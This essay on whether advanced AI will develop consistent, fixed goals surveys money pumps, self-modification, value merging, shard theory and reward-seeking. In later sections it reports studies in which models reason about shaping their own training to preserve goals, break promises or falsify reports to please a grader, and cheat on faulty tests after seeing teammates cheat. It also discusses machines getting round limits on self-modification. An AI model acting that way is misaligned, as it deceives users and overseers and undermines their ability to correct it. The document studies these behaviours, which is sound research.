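One objection to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, made in a comment, is that its proposal makes all the trammelling happen at the first moment. That is a fair description for someone who sees only what the mule does after it sets off, because a utility function that ranks hay above water would fit its behaviour. But nobody could have used that function to predict which way the mule would go, and an identical mule might have gone the other way. The conclusion that exploitation forces agents to have complete preferences also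 fails if Petersen is right, because his agent avoids dominated strategies and keeps at least some of the gaps in its preferences.

Gambles raise a further question about what counts as a loss. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now seems better, because each box is equally likely to hold either object. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, whether they are the egg plus a dollar and the album, or the album plus a dollar and the egg.

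Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that a rational agent must prefer the left box. An agent with gaps in its preferences can do so. On either of the two utility functions in the earlier example of Aumann's approach, the left box has an expected utility of 9.01 and the right box 9. Both functions rank the left box higher even though they rank the egg and the album differently, so the agent can take the extra dollar without deciding which object it prefers.

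### From being exploitable to being fixed

Gustafsson's arguments are about rationality. He explicitly does not claim that anyone is likely to meet a money pump or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects, but predicting what machines will be like requires such a claim. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) asks whether the developers of very capable AI would remove every weakness that an exploiter could use.

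Bales first points out that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent regards some outcome as so bad that it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether 10 per cent or one in a billion. The agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish, because each payment slightly improves its chance of avoiding that outcome. Bales thinks that a machine built to promote well-being might behave like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. A fraudster who promised it infinite value for £100 would not necessarily succeed, because the machine could consider whether there was a better way to pursue infinite value with the money.

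Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how a machine behaves, though he does not argue for this. His main objection, which would apply even if every axiom had its own money pump, is that being exploitable in principle harms an agent only if someone actually exploits it. The exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. For example, if an agent's preferences about a rare mineral form a cycle, only someone with access to the mineral can profit.

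Consistent preferences also give little protection against the usual ways people exploit one another. Fraudsters lie, governments threaten force, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. These methods can all succeed against an agent that satisfies every axiom. Developers might therefore protect a machine better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last few inconsistencies from its preferences.

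Removing inconsistent preferences has other drawbacks too. If an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, following expected utility theory exactly requires more computation than any real machine could perform. A machine could approximate the theory, but this would still use resources. A machine with cyclic preferences might also object to a consistent successor. If Omohundro's driver designed a replacement that preferred Memphis to Chicago, the replacement would sometimes pay to leave Chicago for Memphis. The driver prefers Chicago to Memphis, so it would regard this as paying to end up somewhere worse.

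Bales finds some support for his view in institutions that survive fierce competition despite being exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one among the three directors described earlier. Democracies can behave similarly when one government replaces another. Presumably such exploitation is rare or does little damage, or the procedures have benefits that outweigh it. The comparison is only suggestive, because developers can retrain a machine but a board cannot edit its members' preferences.

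Omohundro anticipated part of this objection. He noted that economic competition and natural selection can act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. He thought a self-improving machine would look for every possible weakness in itself and remove it, provided that this did not take too many resources. Bales argues that it often would take too many resources for what it achieves.

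He concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push advanced AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, mostly in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. A currency-trading program whose preferences formed a cycle would lose money in fees every day, and its owners would soon notice. If the program instead did not rank two investments of different kinds, even as equals, it could choose either one for years without any loss appearing in its accounts.

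## Whether an agent would rewrite its own conflicting drives

People with conflicting motives can make resolutions or avoid temptation, but they can't simply delete a craving. A machine might be able to delete a motive, because its motives are part of its software. According to the second half of step 4 of the argument, a capable machine would use this ability to make its motives consistent.

### Searching for weaknesses

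Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to repair even weaknesses that no rival was exploiting yet, if the repair took few enough resources. Natural selection cannot look ahead like this. On an island without rats, nesting on open ground does a seabird no harm, so selection does not remove the habit until rats arrive.

He also argued that self-modification matters more than other actions because it affects everything the machine does afterwards. A faster algorithm brings a permanent benefit, but a slight change to the machine's goals could make it work permanently against its present ones. His example is a machine that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. He therefore expected machines to study themselves closely before modifying themselves.

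Omohundro thought optimising machines would also make their goals explicit. Their makers may have left these goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. If they stay implicit, later versions of the machine may lose them by accident when they modify themselves again. Where goals conflict, making them explicit includes settling how much each one counts, which is what a utility function does. Omohundro added that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational.

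He doubted that designers could prevent any of this. They might deny the machine access to its own code, or give it something like nausea at the thought of changing itself. The machine could respond by building a second machine to run the altered program, or by running new software on top of the old. But this assumes that the machine has some goal stronger than its aversion to changing itself, since otherwise it would have no reason to look for a way round that aversion.

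### Why an agent would want explicit goals

An online discussion, *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, begins with a machine that makes intelligent decisions without any component devoted to goals. People can describe its decisions as serving certain ends, but the person who started the discussion saw no reason why the machine would try to stabilise those ends. "Working out what I really want" sounds meaningful to people because they have a word for goals, but a machine might have nothing that corresponds to it.

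One participant replied that an agent, by definition, steers the future towards certain outcomes, and that its own later versions are a powerful and easily controlled part of that future. An agent that steers well will therefore leave behind versions that steer the same way. Another participant pointed out that an agent could do this without ever stating its goals, just as twelve has factors whether or not the person counting to it thinks about them. A machine could preserve its goals by leaving the relevant code alone, and would need to understand them only if it wanted to change that code.

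A more sceptical participant thought Omohundro's argument was true only of machines built to fit it. Chess programs play better than any human, yet none guards itself against being switched off, and more computing power would not change that. Omohundro's defenders answered that these programs cannot represent anything beyond the board. That seems right, but it means that skill at achieving a goal is not enough to make a machine protect itself. The machine also needs a picture of the world that includes itself, and a goal that concerns that world.

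The discussion also quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would at first improve itself haphazardly, making changes that were useful on balance but might shift its values. Eventually it would become intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, which would then stay fixed for ever. If so, its permanent values would depend partly on accidents in the haphazard period.

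Even an agent with real preferences might not try to make them consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, gives roughly these conditions for an agent to do so without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- It has a realistic chance of losing enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent.
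- It can alter its own preferences.

A loss may not motivate an inconsistent agent to change, because its preferences can conflict about what counts as a loss. Suppose a machine treats an apple as worth exactly $1 in some exchanges and exactly $2 in others. It buys an apple for $2, sells it for $1, and is a dollar poorer. It prefers $2 to $1 when it compares them directly, so by that judgement it has lost something. But it also regards $2 as just as good as the apple, and the apple as just as good as $1, which implies that it has lost nothing. Its preferences do not determine which of these judgements should give way, and they could equally support a change that made it less consistent.

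Grace accepts that an inconsistent creature may have no reason, by its own standards, to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often want to. People do seem to judge their trades by directly comparing where they started with where they ended up. Someone who notices that they have paid for a series of trades that left them where they began feels cheated, and doesn't conclude that the money never mattered. A machine might pick up the same habit from its makers or from human writing, but the habit doesn't follow from the axioms.

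An agent might also think it dangerous to become an expected utility maximiser. A maximiser will give up anything missing from its utility function for the slightest gain in what the function includes. If a machine left one of its values out when writing that function, it could lose the value irreversibly, and the risk would be greatest for a machine that did not understand itself well. The argument that a machine would become a maximiser to avoid small losses is also somewhat circular. A maximiser would find any avoidable loss unacceptable, but a machine that is not yet one could tolerate small losses, as people do when they occasionally buy an extended warranty they don't need.

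### Merging two drives

Suppose that a machine does want to settle the conflict between its drives. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society's preferences relate to those of its members, and it applies equally well to an agent and its drives. Give each drive *i* a utility function *u*ᵢ, which scores outcomes by how well they satisfy that drive, and let *U* be the utility function of the whole agent. The theorem has four conditions:

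- Each drive ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The whole agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- The agent and all the drives use the same probabilities.
- If every drive ranks two lotteries equally, so does the agent.

It follows that

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*,

where the *w*s are fixed weights and *c* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. If the agent also prefers one lottery to another whenever some drive ranks it higher and none ranks it lower, the weights can all be positive.

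With two drives, the last condition means that *U* can depend only on the two drives' scores. Under expected utility theory, the value of a coin toss between two options is halfway between their values, both on each drive's scale and on the agent's. *U* must therefore be a weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant, because no other formula always turns halfway scores into a halfway total.

Other ways of combining drives therefore break one of the conditions. Suppose an agent judges every lottery by the lower of the two drives' expected scores. It rates an option that scores 10 and 0, and another that scores 0 and 10, at 0. But a coin toss between them has expected scores of 5 and 5, so the agent prefers the toss to either option, which violates independence. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society might reasonably prefer such a toss when the scores belong to two people,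 because it gives both a fair chance. This objection has less force within a single agent, because a drive is not a person who can be treated unfairly.

Suppose a machine looks after a garden and has two drives, one to grow flowers and one to grow vegetables. The garden has four plots, which suit the two crops differently. Each plot adds the following to the score of whichever drive gets it for the whole season.

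| Plot | Flowers | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 6 |

At first the drives take turns controlling the machine, and whenever control changes, it digs up what it planted before. If this wastes half the season and the two crops split the rest equally, each drive scores a quarter of 15, or 3.75. If the machine instead maximised the sum of the two scores, it would give each plot to the crop that does better there. Flowers would get A and B, vegetables would get C and D, and each drive would score 11.

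Other weights give other results.

| Weight on flowers divided by weight on vegetables | Plots with flowers | Flower score | Vegetable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | None | 0 | 15 |
| 1/6 to 3/5 | A | 6 | 14 |
| 3/5 to 5/3 | A and B | 11 | 11 |
| 5/3 to 6 | A, B and C | 14 | 6 |
| Above 6 | All | 15 | 0 |

Anywhere between 1/6 and 6, both drives do better than they did when they were undoing each other's work.

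Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole agent is already consistent, so it doesn't give the machine a reason to merge its drives. The reason comes from a related fact. If a machine can choose at random between plans, and its current plan does not maximise any weighted sum of the drives' scores, some alternative would raise every drive's score.

The weights also need to stay the same between decisions. Suppose the machine has two identical gardens, and gives flowers a third of the weight of vegetables in one and three times their weight in the other. It scores 6 on flowers and 14 on vegetables in the first garden, and the reverse in the second, for a total of 20 on each drive. Equal weights in both gardens would have given 22 on each. A machine whose weights changed with its mood would waste effort in the same way, even if each decision looked sensible on its own.

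A merged agent can still serve all its original drives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a "resource balance principle" for sharing resources among an agent's parts. The agent should move resources to wherever they add most to its total utility, until a little more would be equally useful everywhere. In the garden, the agent would move working hours from vegetables to flowers until the next hour on either added the same utility.

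The first condition may be the hardest to meet. A craving may have no settled ranking of gambles, and it may grow or fade with the state of the body, so that no single utility function describes it. An agent with such drives would have to make each one consistent before it could add them together.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem does not determine the weights. Even "equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen a common scale, because the units of utility are arbitrary. For example, doubling every number in the flower column and halving the weight on flowers would leave the machine's behaviour unchanged.

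The weights could come from bargaining, where the result depends on what would happen without a deal. Suppose the drive to grow flowers controls the machine almost all the time, so that without a deal the plots score 12 for flowers and 1 for vegetables. Equal weights would lower the flower score to 11. If each plot gets one crop for the season, the only plan that raises both scores is flowers in A, B and C, which scores 14 for flowers and 6 for vegetables. To produce that plan, the weight on flowers has to be between 5/3 and 6 times the weight on vegetables. A merger that raises both scores may therefore preserve most of the advantage that one drive had before.

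The conflict may end without a compromise. If the machine gains the ability to edit itself while the drive to grow flowers is in control, it could set the ratio above 6 and never plant another vegetable. This would make it perfectly consistent, but so would a fair compromise. We can therefore predict little about which of an agent's goals will survive from the pressure towards consistency. An agent that foresaw such a takeover might hurry to rewrite itself before its mood changed.

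### What a veto costs

An agent can also keep its drives separate and let each one block changes. *Why Not Subagents* recounts Wentworth's original argument that we can describe a system with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, if nobody can exploit the system. Financial markets were his main example.

Suppose the gardening machine replants a plot only if neither drive's score falls. It starts with vegetables in A and B and flowers in C and D, so each drive scores 4. Replanting A with flowers would add 6 to the flower score but take 1 from the vegetable score. Replanting D with vegetables would add 6 to the vegetable score but take 1 from the flower score. The machine therefore does neither, and it doesn't replant B or C alone either. It stays at 4 and 4, although replanting A and D together would give 9 and 9, and replanting all four would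 give 11 and 11.

Nobody can money-pump this machine, because it never accepts a change that lowers either score. It loses only by missing opportunities. The speakers in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* disagree about whether that matters. One says competition gives systems an obvious reason to stop others draining their resources, but no similarly strong reason to stop their preferences depending on their past path. The other expects very capable AI not to pass up free gains. Both could be right about different machines. A rival may never take advantage of an opportunity the machine misses, but a machine that reviews its own decisions could notice that it scored 4 when it could have scored 11.

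The parties can solve this by agreeing on several changes as a package, as in the earlier example of the shared pizza. This is harder if they disagree about the future. In the garden, one part of the machine might predict a wet summer and another a dry one. They could still make a bet, for example by giving vegetables more weight if it rains, but the weights would then depend on the weather, unlike the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem.

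Wentworth and Lorell also apply their argument to economics. Most economists think that real markets do not behave as though they had a single utility function. If that is right, Wentworth and Lorell say, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. But traders have had plenty of time and incentive to do this, so the lack of such contracts may instead show that they are hard to write. They might be easier to arrange between parts of one machine, which could read each other's code and would not need lawyers to draft the terms.

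### Replacing values with simpler ones

A weighted sum keeps all the original drives and fixes the balance between them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a different process, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. He compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about total welfare and explain the other intuitions in terms of it.

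Replacing several values with a simpler one can settle conflicts that the original values left open. A person who thinks they must keep promises and prevent harm may have no way to decide when they cannot do both, whereas a utilitarian values both duties only for their effects on welfare and can compare those effects. But the new value sometimes goes against the intuitions it was supposed to explain. Ngo calls the desire to keep existing values "conservatism" and thinks agents trade it off against simplicity. He thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity.

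He suggests how this might happen in an AI that starts with several values its users mostly approve of. If it valued both obedience and human morality, it might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. If it valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, it might come to value influence over people instead. Influence helps with both, but the AI might then seek it even where no connection was possible. A weighted sum of the two original values would not have this effect, because influence that satisfied neither would add nothing to the total.

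Ngo thinks training could produce such changes, since neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit many cases. A model could also make them deliberately, by reasoning about which new values would best summarise its old ones, if training then built those conclusions into the network. Only the deliberate version matches Omohundro's description of an agent that rewrites itself.

The process may well stop early. People seldom feel any urge to systematise their taste in food, even if they systematise their moral views. Ngo also expects early general-purpose AI to be more conservative about this than people, because brains have less data and a smaller network, and so need simplicity more. An AI that started with ordinary values would probably find an extremely simple and alien goal undesirable and hesitate to adopt it.

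Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *concretisation*. If an AI that valued acquiring resources were trained further in a setting where money was the only resource, it might end up valuing money alone. In people, a general wish for friendship can turn into devotion to a few particular friends. Concretisation too can make an agent's values simpler, by discarding whatever the agent never uses in its present circumstances. Reflection and training therefore do not always lead to broad goals.

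### The cost of checking

All these repairs require the agent to find its inconsistencies, which can take an enormous amount of computation. In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a computer that checks whether a set of beliefs is logically consistent by trying every combination of true and false. For *n* independent beliefs there are 2ⁿ combinations. In his example, the computer tests each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, but it could not finish checking 138 beliefs in 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe.

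Programs can do much better than this on many practical problems, because they rule out large groups of combinations at once. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and an ordinary adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

Preferences raise a similar difficulty. If outcomes differ in *n* features, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Twenty features give 1,048,576 outcomes and about 550 billion pairs for the agent to compare. A weighted sum needs only twenty weights and can never produce a cycle of preferences, but it cannot represent the value of things that are useful only together, such as a left shoe and a right shoe. The agent has to add a separate term for each such combination, and in the worst case it needs as many terms as there are outcomes.

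A machine that works out all its preferences from a short formula therefore needs few resources to keep them consistent. The machine most in need of repair is one that acquired its preferences piecemeal, and it needs many resources because it has to check them against one another. If it has many values, Omohundro's condition that repairs take few resources may rule out most of the repairs.

### How strong the pressure is

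Some flaws may survive because they rarely matter. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness that leads to obviously bad decisions in rare situations but does little or no harm elsewhere.

In one of his examples, an agent chooses between two boxes. A predictor that can read the agent's code has put a loss of $1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and a gain of $3 in the other. Suppose the agent treats the prediction as fixed regardless of its choice, and gives probability *p* to the predictor having predicted box A. It then values A at 3 − 4*p* dollars and B at 4*p* − 1. These add up to 2, so at least one box looks worth a dollar or more. The agent therefore agrees to play, and loses a dollar every time.

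The flaw is in how the agent connects its choices to their results. Its preferences are consistent, since it just wants more money, so checking them would not reveal the flaw. The flaw makes no difference in ordinary life, where nobody can predict the agent so well. Casper notes that in a related puzzle, the same kind of agent would choose to rewrite its code beforehand if it could. The flaw would then last only until the agent saw the problem coming. He supports his hypothesis with thought experiments, so it remains unclear how many such flaws a real system would keep.

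Grace thinks pressure towards consistency can come from the agent itself, its makers, or competition with more consistent agents. Suppose a creature is willing to swap a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. She expects it to reform by settling on a fixed rate of about twelve, since that is close to where it began, and to waste less as a result. A creature that always values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already consistent, so it has no internal reason to change, though its owner may have a reason to change it. If someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and their AI buys them one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better.

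These pressures have not made people consistent. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still insist on inconsistent choices between Allais's lotteries. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference. The human record is only weak evidence about machines, as Grace recognises. Computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer, and how hard it is for an agent to reform itself depends on the means available to it. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent inconsistency in people, for instance because hypocrisy can be useful in a social species.

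### Models that reason about their own training

Present-day language models do not normally edit their own networks. But developers may train a model on its own outputs, or strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score, so a model could influence its later versions by choosing how to act now. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that they had read transcripts of standard behavioural tests and found that one model sometimes takes this into account (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*).

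The model, GLM-5.3, occasionally reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers, who call this *update-aware reasoning*, had not tried to elicit it, and the test scenarios did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habits, during reinforcement learning, of thinking about how its tests worked and how to score highly.

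Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to preserve those goals. This matters for Omohundro's argument because the model sometimes treated its future motives as something its present actions could affect, although nobody had given it an explicit utility function. But his argument also requires an agent to find and remove conflicts between its drives, which the report does not describe the model doing.

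Such reasoning could also set a drive against a longer-term goal. Suppose a model believed one answer was right but expected training to reward another. It might give the answer it expected to be rewarded, reasoning that training would otherwise make it less honest.

A simple drive to be honest would favour the answer that the model believed. The argument for giving the expected answer instead treats honesty as a long-run goal, even if reaching it requires a dishonest answer now. An agent that turned its drives into goals would routinely make such trades. However, a reader could not take this reasoning at face value. The model might give the expected answer merely because such answers tend to earn high scores, in which case the argument about honesty would not affect its choice.

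## What goals training gives to machines

Step 2 of the argument holds that machines need not share the causes that made evolved motives inconsistent. When Yudkowsky defended this step in 2001, he pictured a designer writing a final goal into the machine and deriving everything else from it. Developers of current systems instead decide how to score a model's behaviour and use training to find a network that scores well. The model ends up with whatever motives this process produces. Natural selection also produced motives that nobody wrote down, so it is a reasonable comparison for training.

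### Training and evolution compared

Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns for a lifetime. The human genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, so it can encode only rough drives and ways of learning. Training a neural network avoids this limit because it directly adjusts the *weights*, the numbers that produce the network's behaviour. In principle, training could therefore fit a model's motives much more closely to what developers reward.

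But training, like selection, responds only to behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both goals earned the same score, and nothing in the process favoured the one the designers wanted. Selection likewise doesn't favour either of two rules of behaviour that work equally well in the environment where they evolve.

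Training uses much more detailed feedback than evolution does. An animal's success in leaving offspring reflects thousands of decisions at once, whereas pretraining corrects a network on every word it predicts. Reinforcement learning is coarser, because a long attempt at a task may earn a single score. A common method changes each weight in proportion to

(score − average score) × (the effect of that weight on the log-probability of the attempt).

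Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times and passes three times. Training makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including any idle remarks. If two of them contained a guess about what the tests would check, training also strengthens the habit of guessing. Over many problems, the chance effects tend to cancel out, but any habit that raises scores keeps growing, whether or not the developers wanted it.

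Training and natural selection both work without foresight. Each step of training improves the current score, even if a lower score now would lead to a more consistent mind later. Developers can plan ahead, though. They can test a model, discard it, change the scoring and start again, much as a breeder rejects a bad-tempered dog. This is an advantage over natural selection, but it helps only with faults that developers notice.

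The two processes also start from different material. Selection modifies the bodies and brains of earlier animals. Reinforcement learning usually begins with a network that developers have trained to predict human text, and it can strengthen only what that network tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this point to motives, arguing that exploration determines which ones the reward can evaluate. A tendency that is already common also has more chances to earn a high score. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer dynamics and focuses on a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

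Training therefore removes some causes of muddled motives, such as hunger and the limited information a genome can carry. It keeps others, because it still builds machines piecemeal and responds to behaviour regardless of the motive behind it. Experts disagree about what kind of motives should result.

### Values tied to contexts

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022 as an account of human values that might also apply to trained machines. They start from the observation that reward is an event in training, and not necessarily something the trained agent wants. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the kind of situation where they occurred. Over time this should produce many separate influences on behaviour, called *shards*, each most active in situations like those that formed it.

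*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example of such an influence. If a robot's rubbish detector activates near the centre of its view, a routine makes it grab the rubbish. The robot needs no general wish for a clean room, and it might walk past a spill that its detector does not recognise. A more capable agent could have shards that plan, and one of these might lead it to search for a new route to a familiar kind of reward.

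If this is right, a trained machine will resemble the gardening machine whose weights changed from one garden to the next. Its values may all be stable in a sense, but the weight of each depends on the situation, and no single set of weights fits every choice. The gardening machine could have done better on both drives by fixing its weights, but supporters of shard theory doubt that a real agent would do this. A person would probably refuse a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple function, because it would destroy most of what they care about.

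One reply is that such an agent could still build a separate machine that maximises something. Another is that shards that cooperate would achieve more of their aims than shards that keep undoing one another's work, so cooperation could spread within a single mind. Neither reply shows that the cooperating shards would end up with fixed weights, since people cooperate with their future selves in some matters but not in others.

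Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how agents generalise. This finding fits the coin example and supports shard theory's claim that a learned value depends on the circumstances in which it was rewarded. It does not settle whether a very capable agent would keep many such values.

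### A tangle that a capable mind sorts out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a darker account in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that training won't install the goal its designers intend, and they expect it to leave a tangle of strange preferences. Their evidence comes mainly from humans, including the taste for sweetness. Someone who studied only the diet of early humans would have struggled to predict that people would invent calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares think a trained machine's preferences will be just as hard to predict, and will likewise lead it away from what it was trained to do once it has new options.

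They also expect a sufficiently capable mind to reflect on its tangled preferences and resolve the conflicts among them. The result would depend on the machine's own preferences, including those about how to settle conflicts, and they see no reason to expect the result people would choose. Yudkowsky has moved a long way from the clean goal system of 2001. He now expects the machine to start with motives as messy as a human being's and to become consistent later, through step 4.

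The argument here relies heavily on a comparison with human evolution, which is a single case. Natural selection could not check what early humans wanted, whereas developers can test a model in new situations and retrain it when they dislike what it does. Human text also gives a model a starting point that is far from arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that testing behaviour only rules out motives that cause visible trouble during the test, and that a model can understand human values thoroughly without sharing them. Both replies seem right, but they show only that a model could end up with tangled motives, not how strange those motives will be.

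### Strategies that work everywhere

A third view is that varied training should favour strategies that work throughout it, and working out what earns a high score is an obvious candidate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may win out because training reinforces them in more circumstances. It also points out that a *schemer*, a model that seeks high scores only to protect some long-term goal, needs an extra step of reasoning to check whether seeking the score still serves that goal. If training never requires this check, the model might lose it and simply seek the score.

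People often confuse such *reward-seeking* with *reward hacking*. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses a few cases to separate them. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to spin in circles collecting points. This was reward hacking because the designers didn't intend it, but the agent had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model may seek reward and still behave as its developers intended, for example by not cheating on a test because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it.

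A habit of reasoning about the grader could spread even if it starts out rare. Suppose one attempt in a thousand includes such reasoning, that these attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and other attempts 50 per cent, and that each round of training reproduces behaviour in proportion to how often it passed. The odds that an attempt shows the habit then grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round, and after 38 rounds about half of all attempts show it. But ordinary skill also improves during training. If that improvement closes the gap in pass rates after 20 rounds, the habit stops spreading at just under 4 per cent of attempts.

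The variety of training tasks therefore affects whether a model comes to rely on task-specific skills or on a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the skills specific to each kind get 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, but with 1,000 kinds of task they get only ten attempts' worth. The general habit can get practice from all 10,000 attempts in both cases, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the next.

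*Physics of RL* builds a more detailed model of this kind. In it, each attempt at a task either includes reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, and the AI gets better at whichever route it uses more. In simulations, reward-seeking could still come to dominate from a lower starting rate if training was more varied. The essay calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained without reward-seeking reasoning doesn't help on attempts that use it.

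In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a quantitative description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines and models. Arguments about which traits training favours have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

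If varied training does favour general habits, reward-seeking is only one of them. Arithmetic and checking one's work also carry over from task to task, so this is a reason to expect reward-seeking in particular only if it has some advantage that honest competence lacks. Flawed graders provide one, because a model that attends to the grader can pass where a correct answer would fail.

A model that sought reward for its own sake would be close to an agent with a fixed goal. It would seek reward in every situation, but its behaviour would change whenever its estimate of what the grader would reward changed.

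### Whose wishes a trained model follows

That last feature makes the third view testable. If honesty is one of a model's own values, the model should stay fairly honest when it learns that its grader rewards something else, while a reward-seeker should switch to whatever the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what various authorities preferred. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples of this to imitate.

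A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, so the researchers always taught models that the two wanted different things. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks and users wanted single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second, the model was favouring the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified that authority correctly.

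Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as training went on. When the documents set two of those three rivals against each other, the versions' preference between the two changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more obedient to any authority they read about.

The researchers then gave a model a task in which honesty conflicted with success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

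| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was either the least or the most honest of the four conditions, depending on what it believed about its grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

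These results are the best evidence so far that training can produce something like a general motive. They don't show that the motive is a final goal, because the researchers' definition also covers models that please the grader as a means to something else. The effect also depends on context. It grew clearly on short programming problems and in the test with the promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks. Shard theory would predict this unevenness, although the researchers also suggest that the models may have recalled the documents less often on those two sets.

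All this evidence comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) describes a course project that attempted to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, but the effect did not appear. The difference may be due to how the models were scored during training. Højmark and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained with tests it could cheat. In one feature of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points after similar training.

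### Cheating after a teammate cheats

A model's behaviour can also change a great deal without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code that targeted the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

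When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, so training cannot explain the difference.

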